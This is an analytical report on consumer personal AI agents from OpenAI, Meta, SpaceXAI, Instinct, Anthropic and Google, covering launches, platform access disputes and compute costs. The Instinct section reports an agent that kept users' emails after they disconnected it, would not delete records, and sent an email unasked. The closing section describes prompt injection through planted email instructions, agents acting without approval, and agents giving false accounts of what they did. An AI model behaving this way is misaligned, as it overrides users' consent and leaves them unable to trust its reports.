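The most important change came on 2 December, when OpenAI began bringing dots to ChatGPT Plus. Plus costs $20 a month, according to *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan* (Levytam, 2026), and subscribers pay nothing extra for their dot. The free plan and the cheaper Go plan still don't include a dot, and even Plus subscribers may have to wait because OpenAI is releasing dots gradually, according to *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (Thesis9, 2026).

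In *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, Faisal (2026) presented the release as a victory over Meta and Anthropic, saying their agents had not yet reached European consumers. Meta had released Muse in Britain eight days earlier, though the claim may be true of the European Union.

On the same day, OpenAI began letting dots make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet for Plus and Pro users in the United States, but the user has to approve each one. Muse has the same rule, which is stricter than Grok Bot's documented default. OpenAI also added a screen where users can see what a dot is watching and working on, check results and delete tasks. A product that works unasked needed this screen from the start, because people can't object to a task they have forgotten about.

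OpenAI had promised to publish terms for each plan after the free month. By December, Plus, Pro and Business all included dots with a temporarily enlarged allowance, while tasks started in Codex or ChatGPT Work counted at the normal rate. It is not yet clear how much work a $20 Plus subscription will cover once the allowance shrinks. Enterprise customers can try dots at no extra charge until 13 January 2027, according to らぼまる's *Dots、ChatGPT Plusで世界中で利用可能に EEA・UK・スイスにも* (2026), and billing begins the next day.

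### Two hours of office work

Casey Newton, who had asked a week earlier whether consumer agents were a mirage, tried dots for the newsletter Platformer around the time of the launch. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarizes the test. Newton's dot, a blue cloud named Kicker, did the following:

- declined an invitation to appear on a radio show, because it clashed with another appointment
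- drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy
- answered questions from a bookkeeper
- helped complete a document for an insurance broker, which meant finding the lease, looking things up on city websites and checking budget files
- turned the transcript of a team meeting into an agenda
- emailed Newton's speaking agent about a scheduling conflict, with permission.

Newton estimated that Kicker did about two hours of work in return for roughly 15 minutes of effort. Newton, who had also tried a work agent called Town, was most impressed with dots among the recent agents, calling them highly capable, intuitive and focused on actual work.

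The insurance document is the best item on this list. The answers were in several places, nobody had told the dot where to look, and people put off this sort of form for weeks. The email to the lawyer is less impressive because any chatbot can draft one, although a dot can find the policy and the address by itself.

Newton's testing was limited, and the time saved is one person's own estimate. The tasks also suited the product, since almost all of them involved reading and writing documents, emails and calendar entries, which connectors handle well. Kleinman's difficulties with Muse came when it had to buy things on other companies' websites. Newton's list includes no such task, so the two accounts don't show that dots are more reliable than Muse. A fair comparison would test Kicker on the same kind of purchase, such as the alcove shelves.

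OpenAI's own examples of dots at work are mostly technical. When someone reports a bug in the company's Slack, dots immediately start investigating, and they turn new designs into working apps while staff concentrate on customer feedback. OpenAI has every reason to like its own product, and its staff are unusually skilled users. The company tells people to review important work because dots "can still make mistakes".

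### An assistant for the office or the home

At the launch, Altman described a dot as "an AI helper that always has your back", like the ones in films, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI intended dots for jobs ranging from travel and household budgets to debugging computer systems. The analyst Benedict Evans called the message "rather confused", saying it mixed cute characters and consumer branding with hardcore uses for software engineers and a bit of wedding planning.

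The criticism was fair in September. Dots looked like a toy for everyone, but the cheapest plans didn't include them, and OpenAI introduced them at a conference for developers. It also previewed specialist dots, which an employer sets up for one defined job, such as processing invoices. These have their own identity and credentials instead of using an employee's. Microsoft is working with OpenAI so that companies can manage specialist dots with the same controls they use for their other agents.

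By December, OpenAI was putting household tasks first. Its announcement for Plus users begins with an internet bill that has gone up, the television, and a search for an apartment, then turns to work. Grok Bot had made a similar shift in the autumn. In September, Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product from OpenAI "for billions of people someday", which suggests he did not think dots were that product yet.

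## Instinct and other entrants, and the platforms they depend on

In September, Axios named Instinct alongside Grok Bot, Muse and Siri, although its maker, Spear Street Technology, is a small San Francisco start-up. The company's founder, Noah Shinn, is 23 and used to work at the AI company Sierra. He began a private test in February 2026 with about 200 friends and relatives, each of whom could invite five more people, according to 投中网's *硅谷最火00后，讲透了AI助理的5个非共识观点* (2026). Invitations later sold on eBay for around $300. In October, new users still needed an invitation or a place on the waiting list.

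### An assistant with its own phone number

Instinct has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, but no app. People text it, call it or forward it an email, much as they would with a human assistant. Phone calls and group chats were still in early access on 11 October, according to the competing assistant Pally (2026).

Sacra, which researches start-ups, describes a typical request in its profile *Instinct*. A user texts the agent asking for dinner for four near tomorrow's hotel, at a time that fits their calendar. Instinct identifies the hotel, looks for a free evening slot and searches for restaurants, taking the user's known tastes into account. It then books the table, adds it to the calendar and texts a confirmation. It uses connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar, and computer use elsewhere.

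Shinn prefers to describe more unusual jobs. In one, a couple who had appeared on the big screen at the US Open tennis wanted the footage. They sent Instinct their seat numbers, and it spent about 18 hours writing to the organizers, looking through recordings and asking customer service until it found the person who edited the video. No developer would have built a connector for that task. The story comes from the company, though, and nobody has published how often such searches fail.

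Instinct also writes its replies to suit text messaging. Shinn's team assumes that people read most of the first line and less of each line after it, so Instinct puts the main point in the first third of a reply. If something is urgent, it can phone. Shinn's example is a call about a contract that someone has to sign within five minutes, in which Instinct offers to send a reminder.

Different people's Instinct agents can also coordinate with each other. 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026) translates an interview in which Shinn describes six friends whose agents plan a weekly outing together, using everyone's free time and recent Spotify listening. Each user decides what another person's agent may see, so a spouse's agent might see nearly everything and a colleague's only free slots and emails about a shared project. If this catches on, it would give people a reason to choose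 the agent their friends already use. None of the four large companies has made this kind of coordination central to its product.

### What Instinct asks for

Instinct can read a user's email, messages, calendar and documents. With permission, it can also record the screen, keystrokes, cursor movements, sound in the room and the user's location. Grok Bot and Muse mostly have access to the accounts a user connects and the pages the agents open themselves. An agent that records the screen also picks up content from accounts the user hasn't connected, including a friend's messages in a private chat.

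The first terms of service were correspondingly broad. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* reports that they gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store, modify and publish users' material and to train models on it. By 2 September, users could opt out of training in the settings or put sensitive material in a protected store called the Vault, according to Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?*. Norton sells a rival assistant, but it quotes the terms directly. Under those terms, any purchase Instinct makes counts as the user's own, and disputes are between the user and the shop.

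Several early testers ran into trouble in August:

- Claire Vo, a podcast host, disconnected Instinct from Google and received a summary of her inbox three hours later. The agent explained that it had kept copies of the emails.
- Peter Yang, a product designer, asked it to delete his Gmail records, and it would not. The company later added a setting for this.
- Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor, found that it had sent a harmless email in her name without asking, and disconnected her mailbox.

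An agent's explanation of its own storage isn't very reliable, but in Vo's case the summary shows that some data had remained, and the September terms confirm it. They allow the company to keep using data it has already indexed from a disconnected account unless the user asks for deletion. This default is worse than it sounds, since most people would assume that disconnecting a mailbox stops the company from using its data.

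The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI problems, classifies these reports as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had documented any harm. Shinn told the Wall Street Journal that the team was working on the concerns. By the end of September, Shinn was describing two safety systems separate from the main model, one that screens incoming text and another that can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. Meta built a similar arrangement for Muse.

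The complaints don't seem to have put many users off. About 40 per cent have given Instinct a credit card after three weeks, according to the company, and about 80 per cent of those who connect at least one sensitive account keep using it. Shinn takes this as a sign that trust builds with use. It may be, but people who already like an assistant are the most likely to give it a card, so the second figure doesn't show that giving it a card makes them stay.

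### Other companies' models and $10 billion

Heath wrote in August that Instinct appeared to combine off-the-shelf models with some specialized training. SiliconANGLE suggested in *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026) that the company might be building its own model. By October, 投中网 was reporting that Instinct had no foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can build on) of its own. Instinct uses model routing, with strong models for planning and cheaper ones for jobs such as pulling a date out of an email.

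Siegler points out that a neutral start-up that buys its models from others can switch to whichever is best, including Chinese open models that cost a fraction of the American ones. But its suppliers can cut it off. Anthropic withdrew its models from the coding start-up Windsurf when OpenAI was trying to buy the company, and OpenAI ended its contract with Cursor after the SpaceX deal. Open models offer some protection, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it.

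Instinct's valuation quadrupled in less than two months. The company raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.5 billion, then $1 billion on 28 September at $10 billion, with money from Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Coatue. It had just over 100,000 users at about that time, so it was valued at nearly $100,000 per user.

Users pay nothing for Instinct. Shinn considered charging $100 a month, but he wants a billion people to have it for free and plans to take a commission on what they buy. He rejects advertising because he thinks an agent that is smarter than its user and works for advertisers would be dangerously persuasive.

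Shinn says Instinct's users spend more than $1 billion a year through it, or close to $10,000 each, with about half of the total going to travel. This figure is annualized from a short recent period when the number of users was growing by 10 or 11 per cent a day. An invitation-only service short of computing capacity could hardly keep up that rate, which would multiply its users seventeenfold in a month. The early users are also richer than most people. Sacra describes the intended customers as founders, investors, executives and others who might otherwise employ an assistant.

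Even so, the travel spending is some evidence against Siegler's doubt that people would let an agent book their trips. It is weaker evidence that they will do so regularly, because one flight can cost as much as months of smaller errands.

The Verge tried Instinct in October, after Muse and dots had come out, and asked in its headline, "can it survive Muse?" (reproduced in ClawBeat's *Instinct was the buzziest AI agent around*, 2026). A month earlier, the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives had at first taken Muse for a good clone of Instinct, but decided after more use that this was very uncharitable to Muse (*First Impression of Muse*).

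Shinn calls Muse a feature-rich app, while Instinct tries to make the app disappear. This difference may not matter much, since Muse also works in WhatsApp. Availability probably matters more. By late October, Muse had roughly a hundred times as many accounts as Instinct had users.

### Town, Claude Duet and Gemini Spark

**Town** is the other start-up that Siegler singles out. It learns a user's preferences, connects to email, calendars and work applications, and takes instructions by text or email. It usually handles correspondence, scheduling, briefings before meetings and recurring tasks, so it is closer to Grok Bot and dots than to Muse. Town and Instinct each reached a $1 billion valuation almost at once, so investors evidently thought there was room for a company that doesn't make its own models.

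Anthropic's **Claude Duet**, released on 21 October, makes that position less comfortable. Anthropic's earlier products were mainly for programmers and office workers, but Duet goes beyond them with unprompted reminders and background work. In early November Claude also gained a personal finance feature that links to bank accounts, according to a headline alongside MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all offer personal agents as well as selling models to other developers, so a start-up that buys the best models is probably paying a competitor.

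Google's **Gemini Spark** depends less on other companies than any of these. It runs in the background, prepares briefings unasked, and works across Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps and more than 40 Android apps. Google also has arrangements with services such as Ticketmaster, OpenTable and Zocdoc. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has separate sections for Spark, for shopping and for screen automation in Android apps, which is a form of computer use on the phone. Sacra reports that Gemini had more than a billion monthly users in August, but that figure covers the whole assistant, and Google was still releasing Spark in phases in September. If Google gives Spark to most of those users, it will reach far more people than Muse, which has 11 million accounts.

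### Getting permission from a rival

An agent needs a way to talk to its user, access to what is on their phone, and websites that will serve it. Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon control much of this, and each has its own assistant.

#### Messages

Apple decides which agents may officially work in its Messages app. It approved the first one from another company, Poke, in June 2026, as AppleInsider's *First AI agent for Messages business chat approved by Apple* (2026) reported. Poke gained access through a system that Apple designed for businesses to chat with customers. By August, the start-up that made Poke had sold it to Cognition, an AI company best known for its coding agent.

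WhatsApp has been harder to enter. Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from it in autumn 2025, which also limited Poke there, according to Claw Times. Meta said the chatbots strained a system meant for businesses to answer their customers. The European Commission suspected that the rule would leave Meta's assistant as the only one in the app, and opened a formal competition investigation in December 2025. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that Meta should let rivals back in while the investigation continued. Meta responded in March by offering to readmit them in Europe for a year, for a fee.

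That offer didn't end the investigation, and a fee can also keep a small competitor out. Meta's argument about capacity weakened in September, when it put Muse into WhatsApp and encouraged millions of people to message it there. But Instinct was also working in WhatsApp by then, so the ban has not shut out every competitor.

Instinct depends on messaging platforms whose rules could change at short notice. More than half of its traffic now goes outside Apple's iMessage, according to 投中网, but WhatsApp belongs to Meta, which makes Muse. If Apple and Meta both blocked it, Instinct would still have ordinary text messages and email. Those would be enough for booking a table, but people may not want to leave the app where they talk to everyone else.

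#### Phones

Apple lets Siri see the screen and take actions inside apps (through App Intents), but does not let ordinary apps watch or operate other apps in the same way. Apple and the European Commission are in dispute over how much of this access Apple must share, and that dispute kept the new Siri off iPhones in the European Union. An agent running on a cloud computer avoids part of the problem, because it can open a shop's website without access to the phone. But it can't see a message a friend has just sent on iMessage unless the user forwards it.

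#### Shops

The dispute over shops has gone furthest in court. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon said that Comet entered customers' accounts disguised as an ordinary browser, and that Perplexity continued after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a customer's instructions has the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising.

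In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon accounts until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet accessed the accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold within days, so the order did not settle whether other agents need a platform's permission as well as the user's.

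The main dispute is whether a customer's permission should be enough for an agent to deal with a business. Agent makers can argue that a person may send a human assistant to a shop, and the shop doesn't get to ask who employs the assistant. They also see a public benefit, because an agent will compare prices at every shop, which a person would find tedious. Shinn expects companies that profit from forgotten subscriptions and awkward cancellation pages to suffer first. Some businesses will object to agents because they would lose this income.

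Amazon's side has a better argument than this suggests. When one tester used Instinct to book a restaurant through Resy, it took the sign-up code from the tester's email and entered it. Such a code is meant to show that the account holder is present. A thief who has broken into an email account can do the same thing from a rented cloud computer, and the shop can barely tell the thief from the agent. If an order goes wrong, the shop usually has to deal with the refund.

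When a customer sends an agent, shops also lose a valuable chance to show them sponsored products and suggestions at the checkout. Sacra's *Amazon's integration threatens Instinct* describes a further interest for Amazon: the company already owns the checkout and the speaker in the kitchen, and in 2025 it bought Bee, a wearable assistant that listens through the day and can turn a remark into a purchase.

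Requiring agents to identify themselves seems reasonable, since a shop can't check for fraud if the software is disguised. But a shop can also easily turn away an agent that identifies itself, as happened when Muse tried to buy shelves on Amazon. This gives developers a reason to disguise their agents. Grok Bot's option to send its web traffic through the user's own desktop already partly disguises it, whether or not SpaceXAI intended that.

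The alternative is to make deals, as Meta has with British retailers and Google with booking services. Large companies can offer a shop millions of customers in return for access. Instinct has far fewer customers, although $10,000 a year from each might interest a hotel chain.

### OpenAI's plans for its own devices

OpenAI has no phone or operating system of its own, so its dots depend on Apple's and Google's. In 2025 it bought io, the hardware start-up of former Apple design chief Jony Ive, and began planning its own devices.

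Apple is now suing OpenAI over trade secrets related to this work. MacRumors reported that on 14 October 2026 OpenAI made a similar accusation, saying that a former employee had shown Apple confidential information about an unreleased product. The employee had left Apple for OpenAI and returned after six months.

They still have to work together in the meantime. On 27 October OpenAI added plugins that let ChatGPT read and send iCloud mail and manage iCloud calendars. For someone who relies on Apple's apps, that is probably a bigger improvement than a new device would be at first.

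A device would free OpenAI from some of Apple's and Google's rules. OpenAI could decide when a dot may listen, speak up or show what it is doing, which matters a good deal for an agent that starts conversations. Siegler expects both OpenAI and Meta to argue that agents need new hardware, and notes that nobody yet has full control of the model, the software around it and the device. But most buyers would presumably keep their phones, which hold their photos, messages and payment apps. OpenAI would still need Apple's cooperation to reach those, and Amazon's to buy anything on Amazon.

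## What the agents cost to run and who pays

Each time an agent calls its model, someone has to pay for compute, the processing capacity the model runs on. A personal agent uses far more compute than a chatbot, and in early November 2026 both SpaceXAI and OpenAI acknowledged that this was a problem. At the time, Meta was giving Muse away and Apple charged nothing extra for Siri, so the price to the user is a poor guide to what an agent costs to run.

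### Why an agent uses more compute than a chatbot

Model companies measure work in tokens and charge separately for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. The input includes the conversation so far, according to xAI's *Grok 4.5* listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace. This hardly matters when a chatbot answers one question, but an agent calls its model again after every search, click or message. Each time, the model has to reread its instructions, notes and the results of earlier steps.

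Suppose an agent starts a job with 10,000 tokens of instructions and notes, and each step adds 2,000 more, such as a web page and the model's request to open it. (These are round numbers, for illustration.) The first call reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the twentieth 48,000. Over n steps the model reads 10,000n + 1,000n(n − 1) tokens in total. The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a job with twice as many steps costs more than twice as much. At $2 per million input tokens, which is Grok 4.5's list price, the costs are as follows:

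| Steps in the job | Input tokens read | Cost at full price | Cost if rereading is 90 per cent cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| 20 | 580,000 | $1.16 | $0.20 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | $3.92 | $0.55 |

The last column shows the effect of caching, which saves the model's work on text it has already read so that it doesn't have to process that text again. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input rate for cached text in its tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and the table applies the same discount. Caching is especially useful for agents because they reread so much. It works only while the cache is still available and the beginning of the prompt hasn't changed, so the full rate may apply again for an agent that runs every half hour. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI's announcement of two cheaper models, includes a section on caching.

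Even with perfect caching, the twenty-step job costs about ten times as much as a single answer. Very long jobs can cost even more, because once a Grok 4.5 request reaches 200,000 tokens, xAI applies a separate long-context rate to all of it. In the example above, that would happen at the 96th step.

xAI advertises that Grok 4.5 solves tasks in less than half the steps that comparable models need. If that holds for the forty-step job, cutting it to twenty steps would reduce its full-price cost by about 70 per cent.

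Unlike chatbots, agents also use compute when nobody has asked them for anything, as with OpenClaw's heartbeat or a dot's proactive research.

The software around the main model adds to the cost. Each of a dot's subagents has its own text to process, as does the model that reviews the dot's actions. OpenAI does not count these safety checks towards a subscriber's limits in ChatGPT Work and Codex, but it still has to run them. The cloud computer also needs memory, storage and a working browser. SpaceXAI saves some money on this by sharing one machine among all of a user's Bots.

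### What $300 buys at list price

SpaceXAI's most expensive plan at launch cost $300 a month. A useful comparison is how much model use $300 would buy from a company that charges by the token.

Grok 4.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. If an agent reads ten tokens for every one it writes, ten million input tokens and one million output tokens cost $26. At that rate, $300 a month buys about 127 million tokens, or about 4.2 million a day.

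That is plenty for a person typing questions, but an agent can use it up without doing anything useful. OpenClaw's heartbeats use about 4.8 million tokens a day if each one includes the whole conversation. Nearly all of those tokens are input, so they would cost about $9.60 a day, or $288 a month, leaving $12 for tasks. Running each heartbeat in a fresh session, a design decision the user never sees, cuts the cost to at most $14.40 a month for the same number of checks.

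By November, access to Grok Bot started at $30 a month. At list price, $30 covers seven of the forty-step jobs in the table, or 54 with perfect caching.

These figures don't show SpaceXAI's actual cost, because a list price normally includes a profit and SpaceXAI runs its own models on its own machines. Grok Bot also uses other companies' models for some requests. The $300 calculation leaves out cached input, which would reduce the cost, and the cloud machine, which would add to it.

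Other estimates also show a large gap between subscription and list prices. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) cites a June analysis which found that using a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription to its limit could cost $14,000 if billed by the token, 70 times the subscription price. OpenAI can afford a few customers like that if most subscribers use much less than they are allowed, but an agent that works overnight makes the limit easier to reach.

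### Musk cuts Grok Bot's allowance

On 1 November 2026, a Grok Bot user asked Elon Musk on X to reset a weekly allowance that had run out four days early. Musk replied, "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue."

Users had been complaining for about a week. One user's consumption rose from 56 per cent of the allowance to 100 per cent in an hour, TechSpot reported, and another calculated that Grok Bot had in effect become three times as expensive. Some of those complaining had given agents only light work or had not used them at all. They may have been affected because Grok, Grok Bot and Cursor had shared one allowance since October. It was not clear whether SpaceXAI had tightened every plan or only the cheapest. Many users complained about the lack of warning, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* reported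 that users called the move a "rug pull". When one person objected, Musk asked whether upgrading to a higher plan would be too expensive.

Musk gave no figures for cost or revenue, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was. The timing suggests that the product's success widened it. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that paid weekly users had doubled in a month to 800,000 by early October, and that each was using it more. Most software companies spend almost nothing when a paying customer uses their product more, but each additional job Grok Bot does adds to the company's costs while the subscription price stays the same.

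SpaceX also rents capacity on the same data centre machines to Anthropic and Google. Such leases produced much of the growth in its AI revenue, which reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter. Even if all 800,000 users had paid $200 a month for the whole quarter, they would have brought in only about 6 per cent of that. Musk said SpaceX aimed to split its compute equally between its own products and its tenants, though Grok Bot might eventually take most of it.

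The cost of running Grok Bot includes the rent SpaceX gives up by not leasing the same computing capacity to other companies. Musk told analysts that these companies "hounded" SpaceX for capacity and were renewing their contracts at higher prices. As those prices rise, Grok Bot can become more expensive to offer even if it uses no more electricity.

### OpenAI sends some tasks to smaller models

The evening after Musk's reply, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that dots were "on the compute heavy side". Forlini (2026), in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, asked whether personal agents might fail from the start. Fry expected efficiency gains to cut costs rapidly, even as the models got better.

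The next day OpenAI introduced model routing for dots. Every task had gone to GPT-6 Astra, but a router now sends some to other models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which is smaller and needs less compute. On the rate card for OpenAI's office tools, input to an earlier Terra model costs a fifth as much as input to Astra. If GPT-6.1 Terra also cost a fifth as much as Astra and handled 80 per cent of a dot's work, the cost of running the models would fall by 64 per cent.

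Whether users would notice depends on how hard their errands are. On 2 November OpenAI published *LifeVal*, a test of how well its models handle everyday tasks such as finding childcare, managing money and filling in government forms. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6 per cent across the 169 tasks, while the older GPT-5.6 scored 80.0 per cent at about half the estimated cost. GPT-5.2 scored only 49.3 per cent. On this evidence, it would be wasteful to use the best model for everything. But OpenAI chose the tasks and has not released the full set or the scoring method, so outsiders can't repeat the test or try it on a competitor's agent.

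Routing also carries risks because the router has to choose a model before the task has been attempted, and an email that looks routine can turn out to involve a legal dispute. If the smaller model fails and the larger one has to start again, OpenAI pays for both attempts.

At the launch, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra's better alignment as a reassurance, but five weeks later some tasks were going to smaller models. Those models may behave just as well, but OpenAI ran its published September tests of dots on Astra, so the results don't automatically apply to them.

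The improvement Fry predicted came quickly. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI put the cost of Sol at about one-seventh that of GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in LifeVal. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI had already been testing dots with selected Plus subscribers in November. On 2 December OpenAI began offering them to all Plus subscribers.

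OpenAI credited efficiency for the expansion, which is plausible because the price of a dot and the cost of running it fell by roughly similar proportions. The cheapest plan with a dot went from $100 a month to $20, a fifth as much, while the work cost about a seventh as much on the tasks that suit Sol. Altman had told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI limited the first release partly because dots needed so much compute and partly to learn how people used them.

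That is probably not the whole explanation. *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI planned to halve the usage included in its $200 plan. After complaints, it dropped the cut on 29 October and doubled several other allowances, just as Grok Bot's users were running into tighter ones. The larger allowance for dots would also continue "for now", according to a post by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux quoted in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026). A company that was short of compute but worried about losing customers to Muse might do the same. OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned, so the fact that it offers something at $20 doesn't show that $20 covers the cost.

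### Subscriptions and credits

OpenAI and SpaceXAI charge mainly by subscription, so they have no direct stake in what the agent recommends, which is an advantage for the user. To keep a subscriber, they only need the agent to remain useful. OpenAI earns the same amount whether a dot buys its user a new television or spends an hour finding that the user doesn't need one.

The company and the customer have conflicting interests in how much work the agent does, because once the customer has paid, every extra step reduces the company's profit. The company can save money by lowering the usage allowance, choosing a smaller model or making the agent stop sooner. Users will notice a lower allowance when they run out, but they are much less likely to notice that an agent compared three insurance quotes instead of ten.

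Both companies also sell credits to people who run out, which gives them an incentive to make agents less efficient. An agent that takes forty steps to do a twenty-step job uses up the allowance faster, so the customer needs to buy more credits sooner. Competition should limit this, and a company that is short of compute has reason to avoid waste. But customers pay for the model's inefficiency and can't check it.

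OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that ChatGPT and Codex share one allowance from December, measured in tokens, and that larger models and complex tasks use more of it. Quick chat answers don't count towards it. OpenAI still treats dots more generously than other work, but if it starts counting them at the normal rate, people will be paying for research they didn't request. They would then have a good reason to turn off proactive work, the feature that distinguishes a dot from a chatbot.

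Token allowances are also hard to understand. The headline of TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* quotes a Plus subscriber under the new system, who would have run out in less than half an hour at that pace. Few people can guess whether sorting out a refund will use 1 per cent of their allowance or 20. A price per finished job, which neither company offers to ordinary subscribers, would be easier to understand and would make the company pay for the agent's false starts.

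### A share of what the agent buys

Meta plans to fund Muse mainly by taking a cut of transactions, so people can try the agent for free and Meta has a reason to make sure purchases go through. Muse used compute during the hour it spent waiting for Amazon's blocked page, but Meta earned no fee.

Meta has a conflict of interest because it earns money when people buy things. If a user asks what to do about a broken vacuum cleaner, the best answer may well be to repair it, but Meta earns a fee if the user buys a new one. If the fee is a percentage of the price, Meta earns more from an expensive one. The agent could also favor shops that pay Meta, even without showing anything that looks like an advertisement. A biased recommendation from an agent is harder to spot than a sponsored search result, because the user may never see the options it left out.

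Meta has some reason to resist this. Users can return many of Muse's purchases for free, and people who keep sending things back will stop asking it to shop. That gives them more protection against shelves that don't fit than against shelves that cost £20 too much. Showing the fee on each purchase and the cheapest suitable alternative that Muse rejected would help with overpricing.

Fees also have little connection with costs. Going through a year of school emails takes a lot of compute and earns nothing, while booking a flight might take a few minutes and earn a good commission, so commissions have to cover the cost of the unpaid tasks. If Muse cost Meta $5 a month per user and the fee were 2 per cent, the average user would have to spend $3,000 a year through it for Meta to break even. Instinct claims its users spend more than three times that, but they are unusually rich.

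Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps, Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Muse is expensive to run for now, but he told analysts in October that Meta intended to make it ten times as efficient within a year. He also expects large profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). In the meantime, Meta's advertising business pays for Muse, but Instinct has no such business to draw on.

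### The phone pays for Siri

Most of what Apple earns from Siri comes indirectly, from sales of devices that can run it. The buyer also supplies much of the computing power. When the new Siri sets a reminder using the model on an iPhone, the owner has already paid for the chip and pays for the electricity. Apple pays for computing only when a request goes to a server.

This gives Apple a strong reason to keep requests on the phone, which is also good for privacy. Of the four companies, Apple has the least to gain from what its assistant recommends, because it doesn't need to steer people towards a particular shop or get them to spend more time with Siri.

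But Apple is paid for a phone once, and the buyer may then use Siri on it for four or five years. Long background jobs on a server would cost Apple money throughout those years and bring in nothing unless they helped sell the next phone or a storage plan. This may be another reason Siri doesn't work overnight, besides safety and Apple's late start. If Apple does add a real agent, it will have to cover the cost from the price of the device or start charging for the agent.

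Apple's other conflict is with owners of older phones. Apple benefits when a new feature needs a new device, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the requirement is technical. The memory needed to run a model on the phone is a real limit, but it doesn't explain why an older iPhone couldn't send more of its requests to a server. The cost of handling those requests might explain it. Apple also gains if its assistant works best with its own devices and apps, because that makes it harder for people who rely on Siri to leave.

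### Will cost keep agents from most people?

By the beginning of November, two of the four companies had said that their agents used too much compute, and Meta had said something similar two weeks earlier. None of the three claimed that its agent made a profit. The companies are also adding to their agents' work. OpenAI, for example, plans to give each dot an email address and have it sit in on meetings, so it would have more text to read.

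Unprompted checks would be easy to cut, but they may be what wins people over. Ortiz had been sceptical of agents, having rarely found a helpful use for one. After setting up a dot and entering nothing else, Ortiz began receiving observations that Ortiz found amazing. A dot that waited for instructions would have cost much less to run, but it probably wouldn't have changed anyone's mind.

Events since then have mostly favoured the optimists. OpenAI moved dots from a $100 plan to a $20 one within a month of Fry's dinner. LifeVal suggests this was possible because improving the best model does little for most errands once a cheaper model can handle them. An ordinary household also has a limited number of bills, appointments and refunds. Musk's heaviest users are businesses and programmers, whose demand has no such limit, so their bills are a poor guide to what a typical Muse user would cost.

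Prices may not fall. If Musk is right about the contracts, compute is getting more expensive, so savings have to come from using less of it for each task. Growth in use could outweigh those savings. If all 3.64 billion daily users of Meta's older apps used Muse as much as its 11 million account holders do, a tenfold gain in efficiency would still leave Meta with a bill 33 times today's. Meta would also be competing with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same chips. Forlini notes that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and still lists a shortage of compute among its main risks. Local opposition to data centres could also slow new supply.

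A modest agent should nevertheless be affordable for most people. Running the OpenClaw heartbeat in fresh sessions costs at most $14.40 a month at Grok 4.5's list price. A model that cost a fifth as much would bring that below $3 a month, or about $35 a year, which a 2 per cent fee on about $1,700 of goods and travel would cover. That would pay for an agent that checks the inbox every half hour, but not for long browser jobs, which made up most of the cost in the earlier table.

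Cost is therefore more likely to divide the market than to stop it. Free users would get an agent that runs on smaller models and stops sooner, while people who pay $100 or $200 would get one that can work on a problem overnight. The allowance Plus subscribers get after the temporary increase ends will show what OpenAI can afford better than the December launch did.

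## Errors, hostile instructions and actions nobody approved

If an agent emails a tax return to the wrong person, the harm to its user may exceed the price of the subscription. The agent may have made a mistake, such as confusing two contacts called Anna. It may have followed an instruction that a stranger planted in an email, which is called prompt injection. Or it may have decided that Anna needed the document and sent it without being asked. An agent that oversteps in this way may also give a false account of what it did.

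The user sees the same result in each case, but the remedies differ. A tidier address book would prevent the mix-up but would not protect against the planted instruction.

### Honest mistakes

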